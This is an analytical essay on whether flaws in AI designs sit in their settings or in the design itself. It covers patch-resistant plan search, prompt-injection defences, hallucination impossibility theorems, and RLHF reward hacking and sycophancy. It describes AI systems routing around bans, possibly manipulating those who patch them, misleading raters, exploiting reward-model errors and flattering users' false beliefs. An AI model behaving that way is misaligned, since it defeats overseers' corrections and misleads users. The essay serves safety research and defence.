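Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the replacement is often so similar to what the programmers banned. Imagine a program that scores every plan it can find and carries out the best. Giving people heroin scores 100, giving them cocaine scores 99, and taking out the rubbish scores 20. A penalty of 100 points for heroin reduces that plan's score to 0, so the program gives people cocaine instead. It used to choose the plan x with the highest score U(x), and now it chooses the one with the highest U(x) − P(x), where P is the penalty. Whatever made the banned plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. A more capable program will also find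 plans that the programmers never considered, so a list of bans that worked for years can suddenly become incomplete.

The entry gives three preconditions. The program must be searching for ways to satisfy some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours, and the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what counts as a good result. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that none is a disguised version of the centre. Chess meets the second condition but fails the third, because its rules define a win exactly and nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win. Where all three conditions hold, the entry recommends permitting only approved kinds of plan instead of permitting every plan that isn't on a list of banned ones.

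One commenter on the entry read the whole problem as an argument against building an AI to pursue an explicitly defined goal. He thought a design with this problem was probably unworkable for many other reasons, and that sensible people would be working on different designs. On his reading, patch resistance supports a category objection to that approach but provides little evidence about the alternatives.

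The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed having a system learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. The robot could infer from what the bans have in common that it should not break vases. Armstrong wondered whether a system that learned from enough patches could infer restrictions quite unlike any it had seen. He also worried that it might learn to manipulate the people who issue the patches.

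Arbital's entry on unblocked strategies is more pessimistic, arguing that examples labelled by people are unlikely to cover all the ways a plan can be bad, so the problem will return as the program's options expand. Researchers could test this disagreement by withholding some patches and checking whether a system trained on the rest avoids the behaviour that the withheld ones forbid. If it improves steadily with more patches, the dispute is about how many to supply. If it stops improving while some failures remain, more patches won't remove them. Vases are an easy case, though, and even a good result might not carry over to a much more capable system.

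With prompt injection, human attackers do the searching, but the three preconditions still hold. Attackers have a goal, language allows a huge range of phrasings, and nobody can specify every sentence that might mislead a model. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

The history of SQL injection shows how badly the recurrence test can mislead. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US agencies CISA and the FBI, explains that some developers try to clean up visitors' text before it reaches the database. This stops some attacks, but the alert calls the approach brittle and says attackers can often bypass it. Parameterised queries can eliminate the entire class of flaw, so the repeated failure of clean-up rules was good evidence against that approach but no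 evidence that databases can't safely handle text from strangers.

### The cause test

One test is to trace the steps from the parameter to the harm and check whether the harm could continue even if the parameter were set perfectly. If it could, the parameter acts on a proxy for the harm.

Parameterised queries address the cause of SQL injection. Suppose a library's website looks up readers by name. In the unsafe version, the program pastes the name into a command, and the database has to determine from the combined text where the command ends and the name begins. In the safe version, the program first sends the database a command with a blank for the name, which fixes the command's structure, and then supplies the name. The database can only compare whatever the visitor typed with the names on file.

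A language model has no such blank, because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to natural language lacking a grammar like SQL's, which lets a database separate code from data. They also cite measurements showing that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes models separate instructions from data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. David C writes that such methods "overlay a concept" of instruction and data on a technology that does not distinguish them.

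Filters for suspicious wording address the cause even less directly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. A plausible request may contain no suspicious wording, so even a perfect detector of such wording would let it through.

The cause test can make a problem look hopeless if people stop at the first cause they find. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, so the harm requires privileges as well as confusion. Developers may be unable to remove the confusion, but they decide what privileges the model has. He recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody,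 its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model reading email from strangers could then use only the tools that the company would give a stranger.

People can also disagree about which cause matters most even when they agree on all the facts. The CISA and FBI alert attributes SQL injection both to the mixing of commands with visitors' text and to developers' inattention. In 2004, the makers of MySQL, a widely used database, introduced a technique that can prevent the mixing. Since then, inattention has probably been the more useful cause to work on.

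### The pace test

One test compares how often the required setting changes with how long it takes to notice the change, agree on a response and put it into effect. If a new way around a filter appears every 30 days and each fix takes 10 days, the filter has a gap a third of the time. If new ways around it appear every 5 days, an average of two gaps are open at any moment. Even if every fix is perfect, the filter will never meet a standard of having no gaps. The category objection here is to safeguards that people maintain at this speed, and it fails if they can speed up enough.

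OpenAI is trying to fix weaknesses faster. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it hopes to stay ahead of attackers through "rapid response loops". The company looks for weaknesses with automated tests and then retrains the model. OpenAI has described one such update to the agent in its Atlas web browser, made after its own testing uncovered a new class of attack. A gap does no harm if the company closes it before anyone else finds it, so the calculation depends on who finds it first as well as on how long the fix takes.

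OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams, which nobody has eliminated either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. Misleading or not, it implies a lower standard than the one parameterised queries meet, since people shop online despite the scams. Fast patching might meet that lower standard. But patching at any speed will not satisfy someone who insists that a stranger's text must never cause harm, unless the company finds every gap before attackers do.

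The speed at which the required setting changes is easy to confuse with the speed at which developers adopt a fix. A parameterised query does not go out of date when attackers think of something new, so the required setting hardly changes, but adoption was slow. In their 2024 alert, two decades after MySQL's fix, CISA and the FBI still called SQL injection a persistent defect in commercial software. David C says that it is now rare on websites, which may also be true, but that it took a decade of break-ins to get there. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before developers have learned about prompt injection. Someone who ran the pace test on SQL injection by counting incidents each year might have concluded that the fix was failing to keep up with attackers, when many developers weren't using it.

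### The redesign test

One test is to identify the smallest change that would fix the flaw and check whether it removes something supporters rely on when they argue for the proposal. If it doesn't, the flaw was in a parameter. If it does, the objection to the original holds, and the changed version is a new proposal that needs its own assessment. Being unable to think of a change is only weak evidence that the flaw is in the design, because someone else may think of one later.

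Parameterised queries pass this test easily. Developers had to stop pasting text into commands, but nobody valued that practice for its own sake, and their websites could still do everything they did before.

For language models, one candidate is to build the separation into the model. The *Lifecycle* survey lists several options, including blocks of data that the model can read but that cannot change its goals or permissions. The existing method StruQ gives instructions and data separate channels and trains the model to follow only the first. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) calls this "conceptually strong" but says it requires retraining and changed interfaces, which may be difficult for a company that uses somebody else's model.

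Complete separation might also remove abilities an agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, observes that a useful agent often has to act on what it reads. For example, it may need to learn how to use software from an online manual, which consists largely of instructions. An agent that could never follow outside instructions would be safer, but it couldn't do many of the jobs people want it for.

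The other candidate is to leave the model as it is and put the separation in the software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it keeps untrusted text away from decisions | What it gives up or leaves open |
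|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do nothing outside the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text | The text can still affect content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still distort the answer about itself |
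| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees the text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The value that passes between them may be wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the text | The text can still affect content |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request still determines the first action |

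The map-reduce pattern suits the recruiter. A separate model would read each CV and could return only a number, and ordinary software would sort the numbers. A dishonest candidate might still inflate their own score, but could not lower anyone else's or make the system send an email. *ResumeShield* (2026) also studies CV screening and measures how much separation a team can achieve in its own application when it cannot retrain the model.

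These designs have drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, that their agents cannot take on arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. This doesn't affect the recruiter, who only wanted CVs scored, but it removes the main attraction for a customer who wanted one assistant to handle anything. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports a similar admission about one of the fixes that the NCSC post mentions, whose author said it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

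The category objection therefore looks strong against the general-purpose agent defined at the start, and weak against a narrow agent whose surrounding software provides the separation. The more optimistic papers of 2026 are compatible with this. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says the comparison with SQL injection has "real merit" because it points towards an architectural fix. David C objects that the comparison makes people expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. But he also recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do, so the disagreement is mostly about which lesson developers will take from the comparison.

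Moving the rules outside the model also changes how patches behave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that if software correctly enforces an explicit list of permitted actions, shortening the list never readmits an action it already excluded. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. The position paper considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find its way around any enforcement, and replies that past failures came from incomplete enforcement and do not show that containment is ineffective in principle. That is a fair reply, but defenders of almost any safeguard can say the same, and it will be more convincing when somebody has built complete enforcement and adaptive attackers have failed to break it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for these outer defences comes from fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences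 look so good.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of such systems depend on a policy written in advance, and asks where that policy comes from. A user may say "do not share sensitive data", but a program needs a rule that specifies exactly which data are sensitive, and that can change from one task to the next. Developers could ask a language model to turn the user's wishes into rules, but they would again be trusting a component that can be confused. Part of the flaw would have moved from the agent to the model that writes its rules, which is what the recurrence test is meant to detect.

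The NCSC's later advice is consistent with its post. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August the NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxing (running an agent where it can reach little else), human oversight and tight access controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, also suggests that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before handing them to an agent. David C advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A recruiter who interviews every shortlisted candidate can probably tolerate an occasional inflated score, but a company whose agent reads and pays invoices from strangers probably can't tolerate an occasional forged instruction. That company should have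 the agent prepare the payments and a person send them.

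## Does a proof of impossibility settle the matter?

An impossibility theorem can cover every version of a design at once, while tests give only indirect evidence. That makes it look like the strongest category objection available, but it rules out only what its definitions describe, which may not be what anybody needs in practice.

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false content. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers have proved that hallucination is inevitable, and others have proved that it can be made as rare as anyone likes.

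### Why every model errs somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument, the technique with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper replaces the real world with a simpler one in which a rule f, the ground truth, gives exactly one correct output for every input. It defines a language model as any computer program that always produces some output. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

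The argument has four steps:

1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. This is possible because each input is a finite string of characters.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and write each model's output in the cell.
4. Go down the diagonal and choose a truth that contradicts it. The correct output for s₀ is anything except what h₀ gives, the correct output for s₁ is anything except what h₁ gives, and so on.

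| | Input s₀ | Input s₁ | Input s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h₀ | A | B | A |
| Model h₁ | C | A | B |
| Model h₂ | B | B | C |
| Truth that contradicts the diagonal | B | C | A |
| Truth for the stronger theorem | B | C | D |

Every model on the list now errs at least once. One error might not matter, so Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem. For each input, they define the correct output to differ from that of every model up to that point in the list. In the last row of the table, the truth for s₂ is D because the first three models answer A, B and C. Each input involves only finitely many models, so an unused output always remains. Model h₀ is then wrong on every input, h₁ is wrong from s₁ onwards, and each model errs on infinitely many inputs.

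The list can consist of a single model and its training stages, so the result holds for any program, whatever its size, training data or prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. Xu and colleagues start with a list of models and construct a truth that contradicts them all, whereas the actual truth doesn't depend on what models output. The truth they construct is computable, so some program missing from the list gets every answer right. They have therefore shown that no single training method can learn every possible truth, but not that every model must be wrong about the actual one. The same proof applies to a pocket calculator, because there is a possible "truth" on which 2 + 2 is 5, and nobody trusts calculators less because of it.

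Xu and colleagues argue more convincingly about particular tasks. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters in a two-letter alphabet, which is more than a thousand trillion when n is 50. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with n cannot write them all out once n is large enough. This is a sound category objection to giving such a model the whole task, though the model could still reply that the list is too long.

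### How both theorems can be true

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is one truth on which every model errs infinitely often. (That truth can't be computable, or the program that computes it would be a model that never errs.) But they also prove that, for any truth, a suitable training method with enough data can make the probability that a model errs on its next input as close to zero as anyone likes.

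The training data must have correct answers, and the inputs must come from the same distribution as those the model will face later. If the developers also know roughly how input lengths are distributed, they can calculate in advance how much data is enough. Otherwise, adding data still works eventually, but they can't predict when.

The training method in the proof simply memorises every question and answer in the data and returns a blank for anything else. This works because there are only finitely many short inputs, and extremely long ones are rare.

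A small example shows why the two theorems are compatible. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and input i arrives with probability (1/2)^(i+1), so that input 0 arrives half the time, input 1 a quarter of the time, and input 2 an eighth of the time. A model that is right on inputs 0 to 19 and wrong on every later input fails on infinitely many inputs, but the chance that the next input is one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the developers teach it the correct answers to the next ten inputs, the chance falls to about one in a billion, although the model still fails on infinitely many inputs.

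Xu and colleagues count the inputs on which a model fails, while Suzuki and colleagues weigh those inputs by how often they occur. The count alone is a poor guide to reliability, because a model that fails on only one input is still wrong half the time if that input occurs half the time.

Suzuki and colleagues' theorem also leaves a gap between proof and practice because of the amount of data it requires. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible messages of 20 characters, and a memoriser has to see nearly all of those that people are likely to send. In the worst case, no other method needs much less data. Real language has patterns that a model can learn from far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't assume any, so a company can't use it to predict whether an affordable chatbot will be accurate. But the theorem shows that the diagonal argument is not the reason chatbots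 hallucinate, and Suzuki and colleagues are right to look for the cause in the data and the training methods.

### Models that can decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues give a different argument against the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to any question its database and calculator can't answer.

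Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that any model that answers some unseen questions will be wrong in some possible world. Both sides are right, because Kalai and colleagues hold the truth fixed. Their database would be wrong in a world where gold had a different symbol.

They also have a lower bound of their own, for base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. It rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

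error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often statements are missorted when researchers use the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from false ones. The next term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in its training text. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small.

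Suppose a model misclassifies 15% of statements about birthdays, each question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), and δ is 2%. Its error rate is then at least 30% − 0.5% − 2%, or 27.5%. If further training raises δ to 30%, the bound falls below zero and no longer limits the error rate. A finished chatbot can therefore avoid the limit by departing from the patterns of its training text, for instance by saying "I don't know" much more often than people do in print. The bound supports a category objection to using a base model alone as a source of obscure facts, but not to using language models in general.

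*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Such a model rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

Finished chatbots hallucinate too, and Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that declines to answer. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 from answering.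 Declining scores zero, so answering is better only if p is above 75%.

How cautious a model should be is therefore a matter of settings. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining during training controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Caution can greatly reduce the number of wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post accompanying the first Kalai paper, compares two of the company's small models on a test of factual questions. One declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the other declined 1% and got 75% wrong, though it also gave slightly more correct answers.

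A model that can abstain won't necessarily do so at the right times. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four frontier models. When each wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by refusing every question. A simple remedy was to have each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro under ordinary instructions, the reported scores imply that this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a pub quiz.

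### What a theorem must share with the practical claim

These results look contradictory only if we ignore what each one assumes. Before accepting an impossibility theorem as a category objection to a real system, it is worth asking three questions:

- Is the theorem's standard the one people need? Xu and colleagues rule out zero errors. A company that can tolerate one error in a million needs a different theorem.
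- Are the theorem's inputs the ones the system will face? Xu and colleagues count every possible string equally, including strings that nobody will ever send. They also allow any possible truth.
- Does the theorem allow the same resources? Xu and colleagues allow unlimited training data, which makes their result stronger, but they say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to models that draw on external knowledge, such as databases. Many chatbots can now search the web.

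An impossibility result can still apply despite a mismatch, because it carries over to harder cases. If no version of a design can meet a standard, none can meet a stricter one, or meet the same one under harder conditions or with fewer resources. So a proof that allows unlimited data also applies to a developer with limited data, but a proof that nobody can reach zero errors doesn't apply to a developer who would accept a few. Possibility results carry over to easier cases instead, so Suzuki and colleagues' success with unlimited data doesn't show that a developer with limited data can succeed.

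An impossibility theorem that applies equally to every alternative, as the diagonal argument does, is no reason to prefer any of them to the proposal.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Defenders of the impossibility results rightly respond to talk of negligible probabilities that attackers do not choose their inputs at random. In the numbered example, ordinary users encounter a failure about once in a million inputs, but an attacker who knows the model's weakness can send input 20 every time and always get a wrong answer. The model hasn't changed, but Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies because the attacker's inputs don't come from the distribution that supplied the training data.

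Another of their theorems shows that, for any training method and any amount of data fixed in advance, some set of correct answers and some distribution of inputs make the expected error rate at least one half. The proof uses a pool of inputs more than twice as large as the training set and assigns them arbitrary answers. The model sees fewer than half of the pool in training and can only guess at the rest. The training data come from the same pool as the later inputs, so an attacker who chooses inputs after training has a further advantage. Suzuki and colleagues don't think this theorem matters much in practice, since rough knowledge of input lengths is enough to get around it. That answer is reasonable for ordinary users but doesn't help against an attacker.

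The reply has limits too. An attacker has to find a failing input, and a proof that one exists doesn't identify it. The input may be millions of characters long, so a cap on message length might block it. Abstention also works against attackers. If the memorising program replied "I don't know" instead of returning a blank, and its data were correct, no input could make it state a falsehood, but it would be useless for any question it had not memorised. A developer who wants a model to be useful on new questions and safe against attackers has to know how easily attackers can find its errors, and the theorems on hallucination don't establish that.

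### The RLHF trilemma

The same questions apply to the claim by Sahoo and colleagues that RLHF can have at most two of three desirable properties. They define the three as follows:

- Representativeness: the reward model's estimate of how much people value the AI system's behaviour is within ε of the true average across the population.
- Tractability: the data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required.
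- Robustness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average value people place on the system's behaviour stays above an acceptable minimum when something disturbs the system, such as an attack or a change in how people use it.

They claim that the number of operations needed to achieve ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for a global population grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. Each extra dimension would double this lower bound.

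The numerical standards are hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues don't specify the scale on which people value the system's behaviour, so an ε of 0.01 could be strict or lax. They acknowledge that they have no thresholds for how much representativeness or robustness is enough in practice. Their definition of representativeness also compares only averages. If half the population loves a system and half hates it, a reward model that gets the average right counts as perfectly representative, although their main concern is that RLHF erases minority views.

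Estimating an average also takes fairly few samples. If people score a system from 0 to 1, a standard sampling bound shows that about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples. Training requires searching among many possible behaviours, which is harder than judging one, but the definition alone doesn't explain the difference in sample size.

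Robustness has a similar problem. The definition allows failure in a share δ of disturbances, but the argument for intractability uses a much stricter standard, good performance under the worst disturbance. A tester who tries 3,000 random disturbances and sees no failures can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but may have missed the one disturbance that an attacker would choose. If attackers are the concern, the worst case is the right standard, and the definition should require it.

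Sahoo and colleagues write that they prove the bound, but their preprint contains no proof, only an informal statement of the trilemma and what they call "complexity sketches". In the sketches, they note that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. That doesn't establish that the cases arising in RLHF are hard, or that the computation required grows as 2^d. The full bound is κ × 2^d/(ε²nδ), but they don't define κ. Elsewhere they use n for the population size. If n means the same here, the bound falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they need to show.

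Even if the bound is correct, meeting both standards may still be feasible. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that it would take between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵¹ operations. If these are elementary calculations, one modern AI chip can do 10¹⁶ of them in about ten seconds, while 10⁵¹ is far beyond all the computers on Earth. Where a system falls in that range depends almost entirely on d, which the paper does not measure for any real system.

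None of this shows that the three requirements are compatible. They may well conflict, and someone may eventually prove a version of the trilemma. But the proof would need a defined scale, one consistent standard of robustness and a derivation of the bound.

Sahoo and colleagues' remedies each relax one of the requirements. A developer could represent a core of about 30 values drawn from human rights instead of every cultural preference, defend against about a hundred realistic scenarios instead of every possible context, or accept the use of enormous resources for a few critical uses, such as medical diagnosis. These suggestions are sensible, and each leaves a less demanding version of RLHF possible. The paper also urges researchers to find methods whose resource needs grow polynomially with d. If the bound held for every possible method, researchers could find such methods only by changing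 the problem.

Sahoo and colleagues worry that developers will use the trilemma as an excuse for biased systems. They estimate that current RLHF systems have an ε of about 0.3, which leaves "vast room for improvement" before any theoretical limit matters. On those figures, a developer could cut the error to a third and still be at ten times the level that the trilemma concerns.

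## Are RLHF's flaws in its settings or in the method?

The case against RLHF rests on how the method works and on its results in practice, because nobody has yet proved that it must fail.

### How RLHF works

In RLHF's first step, a language model that has already learned to predict text usually writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer.

The reward model, which developers train in the second step, gives each answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

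chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give an even chance, a 1-point lead gives 73%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%.

In the third step, the language model learns to write answers with higher scores. Casper and colleagues report that without some restraint, models often learn to write nonsense at this stage. Developers therefore charge the model for departing from its starting point, and maximise

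average reward − β × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. A model that stopped giving the worse half of its original answers, and kept the rest in the same proportions, would have a KL of about 0.69. The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of KL.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model would agree 20% of the time and correct the user 80% of the time. In the model that maximises the formula, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

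| Penalty weight β | Agreement if the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher | Agreement if it scores correction 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.5% |

Lowering β strengthens whatever the reward model favours. In the middle column, no value of β brings agreement below 20%, so a developer who could change only the penalty would face a category objection under any stricter standard. But developers also choose the raters and their instructions, time and tools, as well as the prompts, the form of the question, and the size and training of the reward model. All of these are parameters if the design is the three steps, as in Casper and colleagues' definition.

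Developers can easily adjust the wrong setting. Casper and colleagues imagine that raters always value answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 10, but raters notice its merit only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. If developers ask which answer is better, raters choose A 60% of the time, and adding more raters will not change that. If developers ask for a score instead, B averages 4 and A averages 1. Scores take more effort and raters use the scale inconsistently, but the flaw in this example is in the question developers ask, not in RLHF itself.

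### A list from 2023

In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF, classing 13 as "tractable" and 10 as "fundamental". Because of the fundamental ones, they advise developers either to avoid RLHF or to compensate with other safety measures.

Fundamental problems, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome, resemble category objections. But whether a problem has been overcome depends on how much of it is acceptable, and Casper and colleagues don't set that standard in advance. They acknowledge that the distinction between fundamental problems and others is "soft" and call several of their own classifications marginal.

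Two of those decisions are hard to reconcile. Careless rating counts as tractable, although nobody can eliminate it. But an appendix explaining the labels classes a reward model's failure to generalise as fundamental because no finite sample can perfectly represent every possible case, even though better sampling can and should reduce the problem. Developers can reduce both kinds of error but not remove them. Both problems would therefore be fundamental if the standard were zero errors, but might be tractable if a few errors were acceptable.

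The ten fundamental problems also have quite different grounds:

- Three are about imperfection: reward models generalise badly, optimisation exploits their errors, and trained models can fail in new situations.
- Two are about cost: good feedback is expensive, and detailed feedback takes longer to give than simple feedback.
- Two are about human judgement: people can't evaluate difficult work well, and models can mislead them.
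- Two are about values: a reward function may not capture what one person wants, let alone a whole society.
- One is that optimal agents tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals.

The cost problems depend on the budget, and the imperfection problems depend on the size and shape of the errors.

### When does the penalty protect against a bad reward model?

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the language model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error.

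The result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error X is light-tailed, like a bell curve, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. If X is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

In the light-tailed case, suppose that V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under the KL penalty then raises the average of each by 1/β. Half of the gain in reward is error, but halving β still doubles the gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if both parts are light-tailed, the error is independent of the value, and value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. The only remaining question, how far to loosen the penalty, is a threshold dispute.

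In the heavy-tailed case, the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². The starting model then writes an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million attempts. If training raises this probability to 10/t, or once in 1,000, these rare answers add at least about 10 to the average reward (10,000 × 0.001 = 10), while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01. At t = 1,000,000, such answers appear only once in 100,000 attempts. The gain is still at least about 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. The model gives its old answers nearly all the time, so it's hardly more useful than before.

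The KL divergence can be arbitrarily small, so no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the reward from this strategy. This is a category objection to relying on the penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing.

Researchers can measure, at least roughly, which case applies. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best discovery 1% of the time would have raised KL divergence by more than 13 units and the average reward by less than 0.03. The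 search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and total reward is only an indirect guide to the error in it.

The independence assumption is the weaker part of the reassuring result. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on ordinary ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, but their size depends on value. The highest scores will go mostly to ordinary answers that the model overrates, so optimizing harder for reward soon stops finding better ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that something like this explains a 2023 experiment by other researchers, in which true quality eventually fell as KL grew.

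Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, developers can keep RLHF and put an upper limit on the reward, which rules out the catastrophic case. The limit would be a poor choice for an agent that trades shares, because the agent would then receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. It would probably do little harm to a chatbot. The flaw is therefore fatal to one combination of settings, an unbounded reward with a KL penalty as the only safeguard, and RLHF does not require that combination.

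### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what users seem to believe or want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. Casper and colleagues mention it under three headings, one for a tractable problem and two for fundamental ones, which suggests that its cause was still unclear in 2023.

Shapira and colleagues have since traced a likely cause through the three steps. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly. Optimisation then makes agreement more common, as in the middle column of the table above. Because optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward model, the direction of the change depends on that model.

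Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

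These results suggest that changing the reward is one adjustment that works. In the example above, subtracting 1 point from every answer that endorses the false belief returns agreement to 20%, and subtracting 2 points gives the figures in the last column. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test it, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

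The penalty requires a detector of agreement, and building one may be the harder problem. A model can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention, and a detector may classify that as neutral. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach the model to exploit the detector's errors, in which case part of the flaw would remain in forms the detector misses.

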